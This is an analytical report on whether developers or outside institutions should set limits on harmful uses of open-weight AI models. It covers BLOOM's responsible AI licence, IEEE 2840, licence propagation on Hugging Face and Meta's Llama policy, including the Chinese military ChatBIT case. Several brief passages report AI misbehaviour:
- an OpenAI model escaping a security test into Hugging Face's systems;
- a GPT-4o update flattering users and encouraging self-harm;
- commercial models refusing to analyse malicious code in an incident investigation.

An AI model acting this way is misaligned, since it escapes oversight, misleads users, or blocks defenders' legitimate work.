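# Who should set limits on harmful uses of open-weight AI models: developers or third-party institutions

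## Open weights, use restrictions and who could decide them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of those files has the model. The developer, meaning the company, laboratory or research group behind the model, arrives at these numbers through training, in which software adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well on a large body of text, images or other data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

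Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers that publish weights don't publish the training data or training code. An open source licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, also lets people use a work for any purpose, while some developers prohibit using their weights for malware, medical advice or weapons. People disagree about who should write and enforce such conditions, which matters more now that open-weight models are in everyday use. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (September 2026) that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

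### What publication changes

Most people use AI models through apps that send their requests to a company's servers, where the model runs and the weights stay. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer in this position can do, including watching for abuse, closing accounts, changing the safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that its staff pick up suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. The report contains only the misuse that the company noticed, and one intruder ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen access key, but Anthropic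 could cancel the key.

A downloaded copy has no such connection. It runs on a machine the user owns or rents, and the developer may never learn that it exists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing model files. Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters many casual users, but copies on other sites and private disks remain.

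People can also change the models they download. They can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, so that it handles a minority language or drafts legal documents, for instance. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that the developer trained in, sometimes unintentionally. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them more laborious. Not every wrongdoer needs the skill to do this, because one capable team can publish an altered copy for everyone else to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

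Publishing weights isn't necessarily a mistake. Local copies let hospitals keep their records on their premises, let researchers examine a model's internals, and let people outside a few rich companies build on existing models. Developer control also has drawbacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but their safety restrictions led them to refuse to process some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

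### Rules, descriptions, safeguards and releases

Arguments about open-weight models often slide between four things that work quite differently.

A use restriction forbids using a model for a stated purpose. Developers usually list their restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which they include in the licence or terms of service to give it whatever legal force it has. Lawyers doubt that some of these licences would hold up in court. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counts 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Some developers use a Responsible AI Licence, which requires anyone who distributes an altered copy of the model to apply the same restrictions to it.

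A model card is a document that describes a model, often including the uses its developer had in mind, but it does not bind users. Microsoft's card for Phi-2, a small language model, described direct use in production without evaluation as "out of scope", yet Microsoft released Phi-2 under the MIT licence, so a company that ignored the card broke no rule. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. They found a card for 498 of them but an acceptable use policy for only 106, while 61.4% carried permissive open source licences. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up nearly a fifth of the 500, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, and the licences allow any use.

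A safeguard is part of the model or the software around it. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware, or add a filter that blocks them. Refusals apply to every user, including people who never read the licence, until somebody retrains the model to remove them. Use restrictions still apply after a model is retrained, but they don't stop anyone who is willing to break them. Tse and colleagues also note that people who upload altered copies do not reliably carry the restrictions over.

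Use restrictions come after the release decision, which settles whether to publish the weights at all and who gets access first. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.3 model in steps in 2026, citing the risk that it would help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write. A government that reviews a model before publication takes part in the release decision, whereas a law against using any model to write malware is a use restriction.

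Safety obligations can, in practice, also restrict open release. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have imposed monitoring and other duties on developers after release. Developers cannot perform such duties on copies they cannot reach, so the bill, though formally about safety obligations, would have prevented the open release of some of the most advanced models.

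### Five tasks and one clinic

Deciding on a use restriction involves at least five jobs: writing the rule, interpreting it in unclear cases, detecting breaches, enforcing the rule against whoever broke it, and revising it as models and uses change. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can do all five, so it is easy to think of them as one job.

Suppose a small clinic downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computer so that patient records never leave the building. Patients type in their symptoms, and the model suggests what they might have and what to take for it. The model's licence forbids "unqualified medical advice".

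The developer could contribute a good deal to that rule. Its tests may have shown, for instance, that the model gets children's doses wrong. Doctors and health regulators know more about which mistakes injure people. It isn't obvious that there should be a ban at all. Only 8 of the 30 policies that Klyman studied restricted medical advice. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched leading proprietary models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital, so a flat ban might also deprive patients of useful help.

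If a nurse reads every answer before the patient sees it, it may be unclear whether the advice is still "unqualified". The developer chose that word, but a medical board has more practice in judging what counts as proper supervision. Real policies leave similar gaps. Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbade using the model to operate "heavy machinery" but did not define the term. Klyman observes that this ban could plausibly cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands.

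The developer can do almost nothing to detect the harmful use, because it doesn't know the clinic exists. A pharmacist who sees a strange prescription might notice, as might a patient or an inspector. An inspector with authority over the clinic could also stop the service, while the developer could at most sue over the licence. If the clinic had rented the model from a cloud company instead of running it on its own computers, that company could have cut off access the same day. Revising the rule requires both reports of harm, which would tend to collect with the regulator, and the developer's knowledge of whether the next version still gets the doses wrong.

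### The candidates

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, sort the parties into those who build and enable models, those who evaluate them and set standards, and those who implement and enforce rules. The first group is too broad for the present question, because it puts developers together with the platforms that distribute their work, and a platform can refuse to carry what a developer has published. A finer list of the candidates, apart from the developer, would run as follows:

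- Hosts, which are either platforms that distribute model files or cloud companies that run models for customers. They can remove a file or close an account.
- Firms that adapt a model or build products on it. They are nearer to the users than the original developer is, and where that developer sets no restrictions they can choose their own.
- Standards organisations and expert panels, which can test models and agree on definitions but mostly cannot compel anyone.
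- Courts, which interpret a licence or a law once somebody brings a case.
- Legislatures, which can forbid a use to everyone in their territory, whatever the model and whatever its licence.
- Government agencies, which can inspect and penalise where a legislature has given them the power.

Most of these are third-party institutions, meaning bodies other than the developer and the user that set, judge or enforce limits. A firm that adapts a model is harder to classify because it is both a user of the original and the developer of the altered version.

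### The two arguments

One argument for letting developers set limits is that they know their models well. They chose the training data, ran the tests, saw failures that the published model card may omit, and had some use in mind when they built the model. They can also attach a policy on the day of release, long before a legislature could pass a law. They can match safeguards to their rules, as OpenAI did when it cut some of the erotic material from GPT-4's training data because its usage policies prohibited such content. A rule can help even if the developer cannot enforce it. Klyman, who is sceptical about enforcement, still expects companies to comply with licence terms out of legal caution, and notes that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content. Developers' rules also spread to other models, and by 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence,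 including its restrictions. Any precaution needed before publication must come from the developer, because nobody else has the weights.

One argument for third-party limits is that developers can neither see nor stop most uses of their models once the weights are released. Another is that developers' own limits may reflect their commercial interests. Of the 30 policies in Klyman's study, 22 barred users from training other models on a model's outputs or from building a competing service, which mainly protects the developer. More policies named disinformation (26) than harm to children or child sexual abuse material (21), and Klyman infers from this that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. That inference is a little shaky, since all 30 also banned illegal content in general, but there is other evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI reportedly deleted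 a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Developers that give their weights away can also have commercial interests. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, still sells subscriptions and access through its own servers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Developers' legitimacy is also in question, because they write these policies without input from users or outside partners, and no democratic process chose them to decide what a general-purpose technology is for. Misuse also crosses borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing it as a shared international interest, yet one company can still publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An outside body could set one rule for all developers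 and give people who had no part in building the models a say in it.

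## BLOOM's licence and the shared lists of forbidden uses

More than a thousand researchers from universities, companies and civil society built the language model BLOOM in 2021 and 2022. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports that Hugging Face coordinated their project, BigScience, which ran for about a year. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and works in many languages. BigScience wanted anybody to be able to download it, but its members worried that some people would misuse it, so they attached a list of forbidden uses to the weights. They released the code separately under Apache 2.0.

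*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea of a licence like this to 2018. BLOOM's version matters because other developers copied it. It is also a fairly clear test of what a developer can contribute to a rule, since commercial interest explains little of it. Unlike most of the policies Klyman studied, BLOOM's list does not hold back competitors.

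### How the licence works

BigScience (2022) published BLOOM's licence on 19 May 2022. In its opening terms, everyone who contributed to the model grants the user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license". Users may copy BLOOM, alter it and offer it to others without paying or asking permission.

This permission is subject to the rest of the licence, including the list. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces the full list, which has 13 items. Several forbid things that the law in most places already forbids, such as exploiting minors or discriminating on protected grounds, and one forbids breaking the law. Others go further and forbid publishing BLOOM's text without saying that a machine wrote it, letting BLOOM alone make decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and using it to help the police predict who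 will commit fraud. The twelfth item reads, in full, "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". It makes no exception for a doctor who checks every answer, so a clinic that ran BLOOM under close supervision would still break the rule.

Anyone who distributes BLOOM must also pass on its list of forbidden uses. The restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in the next user's agreement, and that user must also get a copy of the licence. The distributor has to mark the files it has changed but may otherwise set its own terms. The duty also covers companies that let customers use BLOOM over the internet, which count as distributors, and models trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM, which count as derivatives. Some free software licences work in a similar way, but they pass on the user's freedoms instead of restrictions. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*,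 published by the RAIL Initiative, the group of researchers and lawyers that promotes Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), classes a licence as a RAIL if it restricts use and requires those restrictions to be passed on.

BLOOM's licence has no general clause that terminates a user's right to the model for breaking the rules. The only rights it ends are patent rights, when a user sues somebody over patents in the model. BigScience reserves the right to restrict a forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no means of doing that to a copy on someone else's computer. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but they can easily ignore this requirement.

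Other licences are stricter. BigCode, a later project that built models for writing software, made compliance with its list of forbidden uses "a condition to the grants". This wording makes it easier to argue that a person who breaks the rules has no permission to use the model, if courts accept such licences at all. A sample licence in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, by Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), goes further by letting the developer disable the software, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and announce the violation on its website for a year.

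Someone would also have to act on a breach. BLOOM's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and a thousand volunteers from a finished project seem unlikely to agree to sue. The drafters later adapted the text into a general licence for other models. Their guidance, RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It also tells users to write to the licensor for an exception if they think a forbidden use would be harmless, so the developer is supposed to interpret the rule as well as enforce it.

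### Turning a weakness into a clause

Contractor and colleagues made the best argument for having developers write these rules. Their argument starts from FactSheets, forms on which a developer records what data went into a model, how well it performs and where it fails. Like model cards, FactSheets are not binding. But Contractor and colleagues reasoned that a developer who already knows where a model fails can forbid the uses in which that failure would hurt someone.

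One of their examples is a model that predicts temperature, wind speed and visibility. It was trained on weather records from the northeastern United States, and its FactSheet reports very poor predictions for anywhere else. Suppose a harbour in Portugal downloads the model to issue storm warnings. The forecasts for Lisbon would look just like those for Boston, so the harbour's staff might have no reason to doubt them until a ship sailed into a gale. Because the developer knew about the problem at release, Contractor and colleagues drafted a clause that forbids users to predict the weather "in any geographic location outside of the northeastern sector of the United States".

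This argument is good but limited. The harbour could have found the weakness by testing the model against Portuguese records, but only if someone had thought to. The developer could write the warning before anyone was harmed.

The paper treats four other models in the same way. An image captioner has a limited vocabulary and always produces an answer, even for objects absent from its training data, so the draft clause forbids using it to identify things for people with impaired vision. A program that classifies sentences as positive or negative was trained on Wikipedia and misreads sarcasm, so users must add human reviewers when they apply it to informal speech. An object detector that performs badly in poor light may not be used for surveillance, and an audio classifier whose developers had not studied different types of voice may not be used to identify people for legal or security purposes.

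Contractor and colleagues offered these clauses as illustrations and did not defend each one, and some of them do not fit the reasons given for them well. The concern about the weather model is mostly with uses that put lives at risk, such as storm alerts and navigation, yet the clause also stops a hobbyist in Lisbon from checking its forecasts against the weather. The clause can also go out of date. The sample licence applies its restrictions to altered versions, so a Portuguese university that retrained the model on local records and fixed the weakness would still be breaking the rule. A ban on harassment does not have this problem, because harassment is harmful whichever model is used.

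The captioner's mistakes may be fine when someone is sorting photographs but dangerous when they are crossing a road. The developer knows how often the captions are wrong, but blind people are surely better judges of when an unreliable caption is better than none.

McDuff and colleagues (2024) thought that a legislature would struggle to deal with such weaknesses. For example, a translation system that gets many words wrong may do no harm when people use it for fun, but it could be dangerous with medical or legal documents. Whether a system is safe for a particular job depends on how well it performs, and lawmakers cannot easily account for that when they write general rules for broad categories of risk. McDuff and colleagues also pointed out that laws arrive slowly. They accepted that governments are best equipped to handle the long-term effects of a technology, but saw licences as a way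 to limit harm until laws arrive.

They are right that a statute is a poor place to record one program's error rate, but that doesn't mean the developer should decide what to do about the errors. A law could require every developer to publish the limits of its tests and forbid hospitals to rely on a translation system outside those limits, without naming any product. The legislature would still rely on developers for that knowledge, but it would decide how much risk patients should bear.

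### Models with no particular purpose

The weather model does one job, so its developers could foresee most of the ways it might go wrong. BLOOM continues whatever text a user gives it, so people can use it to translate, summarise, write fiction or answer tax questions, and BigScience could test only the uses it thought of.

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, traces the 13 restrictions to the intended uses and limitations in BLOOM's model card and to the values in BigScience's ethical charter. The guidance to the general licence similarly separates uses that are dangerous because of the user's intent from those that are dangerous because of the model's technical limits. Inside knowledge of the model is needed only to identify the second kind.

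Most of BLOOM's list concerns the user's intent. People can know that harassment, impersonation and malicious falsehoods are harmful without testing a language model, and BigScience could judge such harms no better than a parliament or a court. The item on exploiting vulnerable groups repeats, almost word for word, a ban that the European Commission had proposed the year before in its draft AI Act.

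The bans on medical advice, automated legal decisions and predictions for the police look more like they were based on BLOOM's weaknesses, but they are much less specific than the weather clause. The list doesn't record how often BLOOM was wrong about medicine, or in which languages. Much the same ban on medical advice would have suited almost any language model of 2022, but it would be a rather poor fit for newer models that are good at diagnosis.

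Users soon found a case that the list's drafters had probably not considered. BigScience invited comments in a public thread, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, which yjernite opened on Hugging Face. A researcher replied that the duty to label machine-written text threatened the whole field of linguistic steganography. People in this field hide secret messages inside ordinary-looking text so that censors don't suspect they are there, and some use language models to produce the text. A label saying that a machine wrote it would defeat the purpose. The researcher thought that such tools might one day help people get around censorship. A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with others, but the restriction already applied to everyone who had BLOOM.

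Meanwhile, the list was reused for other models. The RAIL Initiative reports that the general licence needed no critical changes from BLOOM's. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, also adapted BLOOM's licence. They wrote that their model card had informed the terms, but they started from a list that others had written for a text model. Each such reuse slightly weakens the argument that developers should set the limits because they have special knowledge of their models.

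### Shared clauses and who drafts them

By 2024 there were many such lists, and McDuff and colleagues (2024) examined how much they differed. They collected 77 clauses from seven licences, including BigScience's general licence, Meta's licence for Llama 2 and the licence for GRID, a robotics platform. Two researchers separately labelled each clause by topic. The team then refined the labels, compared them with existing catalogues of AI harms, and identified 22 distinct clauses. Almost every licence restricted discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some mentioned healthcare or military use.

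The lists of forbidden uses vary less than one would expect if developers had based them on what they alone knew about their models. Merging 77 clauses into 22 hides differences in wording, some of which matter. But the typical clause describes a kind of misconduct, and hardly any describe a defect in a particular model.

The same study included half-hour interviews with four people who had 8 to 30 years of experience in AI and had released well-known models or software under such licences. They wanted to share their work but worried about how others might use it. One roboticist needed a clause on physical harm to people and property, which licences written for text and images lacked. This is a contribution from a developer, though it reflects knowledge of robots in general. Another interviewee, a researcher and entrepreneur, said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken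 resources that the team didn't have. A third had kept an existing licence unchanged because users find it hard to tell customised licences apart.

Four people can't represent all developers, and these four had all chosen to restrict use, so the study includes no one who had decided against it. Still, their account is believable, because someone can know exactly how a model fails without knowing how to write a rule that a lawyer would take seriously.

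McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers needed a standard set of clauses with some room for choice, and built a website to provide it. A developer says what it is releasing, ticks boxes and receives a finished licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) reported in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that people had produced 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, in the first 14 months, from March 2024 to May 2025. Each contained ten mandatory clauses, and users could add any of 15 optional ones.

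The mandatory clauses forbid uses such as weaponry or warfare, predicting that someone will commit a crime, and altering a real person's face or voice without consent. The most popular optional clause, against deliberately deceiving people, appears in 25% of the licences, and the least popular, against inciting or promoting violence, in 13%. The duty to label machine-written text, which had worried the steganography researcher, became optional, and 18% of the licences include it.

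The figures in McDuff and colleagues (2025) don't really support the signs of a consensus they saw in the AI community about which clauses it needs. All 308 licences ban warfare because the website offered no way to leave the ban out, and developers who objected to it could have gone elsewhere. No more than a quarter of users chose any one optional clause. The figures do show that a few people who had no part in building these models set the core rules for 308 licences, and that the developers accepted this in exchange for not having to write the rules themselves.

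None of the 25 clauses names a region, a language or an error rate. A developer whose weather model works only in New England could therefore adopt all of them without warning a harbour in Portugal that the model won't work there.

But sharing also improved some of the rules, most clearly the one on medical advice. BLOOM's list bans such advice outright, while the website's mandatory clause forbids it only from a system that lacks the necessary outside accreditation. The clause makes exceptions for research under independent oversight and for use under medical professionals who meet any compulsory certification or safety standard, so a supervised clinic can comply. It also leaves the difficult judgment of whether a system is good enough for patients to people who know more about that than the developer does.

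### IEEE 2840

A more formal body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), also set out to standardise these licences. The IEEE is a professional association that publishes technical standards for many industries. It authorised work on a standard for responsible AI licences in September 2019, well before BLOOM, and its board approved the standard, IEEE 2840, on 12 November 2024.

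The standard sets requirements for people who draft licences and leaves existing law to determine what counts as a licence or a contract. According to the abstract from IEEE (2025), it specifies whether a licence covers an application, a model, source code or some combination of them. It defines the "required clauses" that every conforming licence must contain and lets the licensor add "additional clauses". The clauses must concern what the technology can do, its consequences or where people apply it. AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) adds that the standard also covers common definitions and ways of referring to local laws, such as the European Union's data protection regulation.

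A developer could in principle set the weather model's limits in an additional clause, so the standard is more flexible than a fixed list. But using the standard is voluntary, and the licensor still has to enforce any licence that follows it. The standard also costs about €56 to read, which is a small obstacle for the hobbyists and students who are supposed to follow it.

IEEE is an outside body writing rules for developers to adopt, but IEEE 2840 is not a fully independent second opinion on the RAIL approach, because one of the approach's inventors, Danish Contractor, chaired the working group. Contractor was also the lead author of the 2022 paper, a co-author of both studies by McDuff and colleagues, and one of two contacts listed in the guidance to BigScience's general licence. When the 2022 paper appeared, Contractor worked at IBM and McDuff worked at Microsoft. It makes sense to have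 experienced people draft a standard, and IEEE's board did have to approve the text.

Contractor and colleagues had suggested that if a model depends heavily on the work of a community, such as Wikipedia's editors, that community could vote on the licence's clauses. BigScience did something a little like this by developing its licence through conversations among many of its participants, but those participants were the people building the model.

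### How many models carry these licences

Hugging Face stores models in repositories, which are pages with files and, if the uploader chose one, a licence. The two studies by McDuff and colleagues counted how many of these repositories carry a RAIL.

| Date | Repositories under a RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
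| May 2025 study | about 78,600 | 12.1% |

The last count is calculated from a percentage in the 2025 study, which examined 1.7 million repositories, almost 650,000 of them licensed. The study put the RAIL share at 12.1% without stating which of these two totals it meant. It also put the open source share at 61.5%, but 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than a million, and only 650,000 repositories have any licence. Both percentages must therefore refer to the licensed repositories, and 12.1% of 650,000 is about 78,600. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined two million models, is consistent with this reading, since it found that permissive licences made up over 60% of all the licences that uploaders reported.

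So the number of RAIL repositories nearly doubled while their share halved. The two counts may not cover exactly the same licences, because the 2025 study treats any licence with use restrictions as a RAIL, while the 2024 study counted 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately. Adding these to the 2024 count brings it to about 45,300, and the increase by 2025 is still almost three quarters.

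The share fell because the number of licensed repositories almost quadrupled and most of the new ones had other licences. Neither figure shows what share of developers prefer RAILs, because many repositories hold altered copies of a few famous models, and a copy of a RAIL model is supposed to keep its restrictions. In January 2024 image generators were the most common kind of model under a RAIL, because of Stable Diffusion. Well-known families of language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite, came with open source licences, and so did many of their copies. At its peak, the RAIL was the second most common type of licence by number of repositories but the fourth by number of downloads.

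Newer counts use different categories but suggest that restrictions have not become more common again. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (May 2026) covers about 2.9 million models, almost 70% of which had no licence. Among the rest, the OpenRAIL family came third after Apache and MIT. More than two thirds of these licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines open source. Less than a third had any other kind, compared with 38.5% in the 2025 study. Among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% had a custom licence with use restrictions. That figure includes the licences of Meta and DeepSeek as well as RAILs, and it covers only popular models, so it is not comparable with the 12.1%.

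Some large developers have since moved away from restrictions on use. Google's earlier Gemma models came with a policy on prohibited uses, but *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under plain Apache 2.0 as of November 2026. Open source advocates had always objected to such restrictions, arguing that people should be free to run software for any purpose.

As a halfway arrangement, the developers of the Swiss model Apertus use Apache 2.0 but require people to accept a separate acceptable use policy before downloading the files, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The download page records each user's agreement, so these users can't say they never saw the policy, as they could if it were only posted on a website. But Apache 2.0 lets them give copies to anyone without passing on the policy. Chae and colleagues also argue that the broad rights in Apache 2.0 leave no legal room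 for limits on use. BLOOM's licence avoids both problems on paper, since its restrictions are part of the licence and still apply when the model is passed on.

### Whether the restrictions reach the copies

In practice the restrictions often get lost. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and traced which ones descend from which. More than half of the licence entries were blank. Of the parent-to-child licence patterns they could follow, about 35% were incompatible, or 37% after they used software to fill in the missing labels. The most common fault was a change from a non-commercial licence to a commercial one. In 19.3% of the incompatible cases, a licence with AI-specific restrictions was replaced by one without them, which the duty to pass the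 list on should prevent.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the links between software projects, the models inside them and the data behind those models, and found a licence conflict in 52% of the chains. Most of these conflicts have little to do with forbidden uses. The count includes missing licences and technical mismatches between ordinary open source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and the projects' developers confirmed 11 and had already fixed eight. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences, including Llama 2's and a version of OpenRAIL. Some people evidently drop restrictions by accident and will put them back when somebody tells them. In these cases, outside researchers with a scanning tool told them, rather than the model developers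 whose terms had gone missing.

A copy that carries the right licence can still be misused. McDuff and colleagues (2025) say the tools for checking whether users obey these licences are severely lacking. Software can detect a restricted model in a product, but it can't easily determine whether the product is writing poems or screening asylum seekers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says RAILs made it possible to release models such as BLOOM, but are not enough on their own to deal with the harm that users do. It recommends wider oversight alongside them.

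Like Klyman, Contractor and colleagues expected much of the effect to come from companies' legal caution. They were less hopeful about cases where a large corporation ignored the terms set by an independent developer who couldn't afford to sue. For such cases, they proposed that volunteers keep a public list of violations and find lawyers to take the worst ones for free.

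## Meta's rules for Llama and the question of military use

In 2023 Meta began releasing Llama, a family of open-weight language models, under its own terms instead of one of the shared lists. Meta can afford to sue, so Llama shows what a developer's rules can achieve with a rich company behind them. The hardest test of those rules was their ban on military use. Researchers linked to China's armed forces ignored the ban, and Meta then waived it for the United States.

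### The licence and the policy

Meta lists the forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, which is separate from Llama's licence. In the licence for Llama 3.2, for instance, Meta requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy" and gives its web address.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has four parts. The first forbids breaking the law or violating other people's rights, with examples ranging from terrorism to malware. The second forbids activities that could kill or injure someone, including those related to warfare, illegal drugs and heavy machinery. The third forbids deception, such as spam, fake reviews and presenting Llama's output as human work. The fourth requires users to tell their customers about any known dangers of their AI systems.

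Under some of these rules, other institutions make the hard judgments. BLOOM's licence bans medical advice outright, but Meta forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine and other professions. The law and the medical board largely determine whether a clinic complies with Meta's rule. This is sensible, since Meta has no particular insight into who should treat patients.

Meta also has more freedom to change its rules than BigScience had. BLOOM's list is part of its licence, whereas Meta refers users to a web page for the "most recent copy" of its policy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, interprets this as letting Meta change the rules by editing the page, and notes that the licence includes no process for notifying users. On that reading, Meta could ban a use after a company had downloaded Llama for it. Meta could also respond quickly to a new kind of misuse,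 though only users who checked the page would know about the change.

Meta has also revised its terms between generations of Llama, and some of the revisions have little to do with harm. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade people to train other models on Llama's output. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, perhaps to gain market share, as Klyman suggests. In the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. But according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies based elsewhere may sell products built on those models to European customers. Meta would probably not allow that if it thought the models were dangerous to Europeans, so the restriction looks more like an attempt to limit its own legal exposure.

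The licence also protects Meta by requiring users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against claims by third parties that arise from their use or distribution of Llama. Suppose a small company builds a tutoring app on Llama, the app tells a child to mix two dangerous chemicals, and the parents sue Meta. The company would have to cover Meta's losses. This is reasonable if the company ignored warnings or removed safeguards, but harder to defend if the fault lay in Llama's training, which the company could not inspect. Klyman argues that developers use such terms to pass responsibility to users, who often cannot bear it. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm is poorly placed to enforce the rule against it.

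If a user breaks the terms, Meta can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The Llama 2 licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. People who download Llama 2 from Meta's page on Hugging Face must share their contact details, so Meta at least has a list of names, which BigScience didn't have. But the list doesn't include people who got their copies from somebody else, and Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see what users type into a downloaded Llama or what the model produces, unless users send it to Meta or publish it.

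### A warehouse robot and an electricity grid

The ban on operating "heavy machinery" shows how much a developer's rule can leave unclear. Suppose the robotics company in Klyman's example installs a voice-controlled robot arm in a warehouse. A worker says "put the red crate on the top shelf". One program converts the speech to text, and Llama converts the text into commands such as grip, lift and turn, which the robot's control system carries out.

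It isn't clear whether a robot arm counts as heavy machinery, or whether Llama operates the arm when it only translates the instruction. It also isn't clear whether the policy bans safe uses of heavy machinery. The ban covers activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", "including" uses related to heavy machinery. The company could argue that its arm is slow, light and fenced off, and so presents no such risk. Meta could reply that the word "including" means the policy bans every use related to heavy machinery, even safe ones.

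Meta's guidance on critical infrastructure, which appears in the same item of the policy, supports the stricter reading. In one FAQ example, an electricity company is considering using Llama to help manage Burlington's grid. Meta says the policy prohibits this, without addressing which task Llama would do or whether an engineer would check the result. Meta also says that companies the German authorities have registered as operators of critical infrastructure may use Llama for other work, but not to operate the infrastructure, "regardless of government certifications". The FAQ has no entry for heavy machinery.

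Meta probably knows better than anyone how often Llama garbles an instruction, but the danger also depends on the arm's weight and speed, its sensors, its emergency stop and how close people stand to it. An engineer or safety inspector can examine these things, but Meta can't. The same is true of a power grid. A blanket ban is a defensible first guess for a new and unreliable technology, and Meta could hardly assess every country's certificates. But because Meta doesn't accept certification at all, the people who understand the machinery have no way to correct its guess.

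They can only ask Meta. In its FAQ, the company invites researchers, government agencies and others to email a detailed request if their use is forbidden or unclear, and says it considers these requests "on a case-by-case basis". Klyman thinks some developers may not enforce their policies in areas like robotics, where the forbidden uses can be beneficial. That would help a university laboratory more than a start-up whose investors want a licence that clearly permits its work.

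### Two armies and one ban

Meta's policy for Llama 2 also forbids uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It has no exception for any country, so the ban as written applies to both the US Department of Defense and China's People's Liberation Army.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that Chinese researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. In a June 2024 paper, they described fine-tuning the model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The paper did not establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China,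 a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that a single outdated American model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. This may well be true, as the researchers had fine-tuned ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little text by the field's standards. But if an old Llama model is of so little use to an army, it is hard to see what harm the ban prevented.

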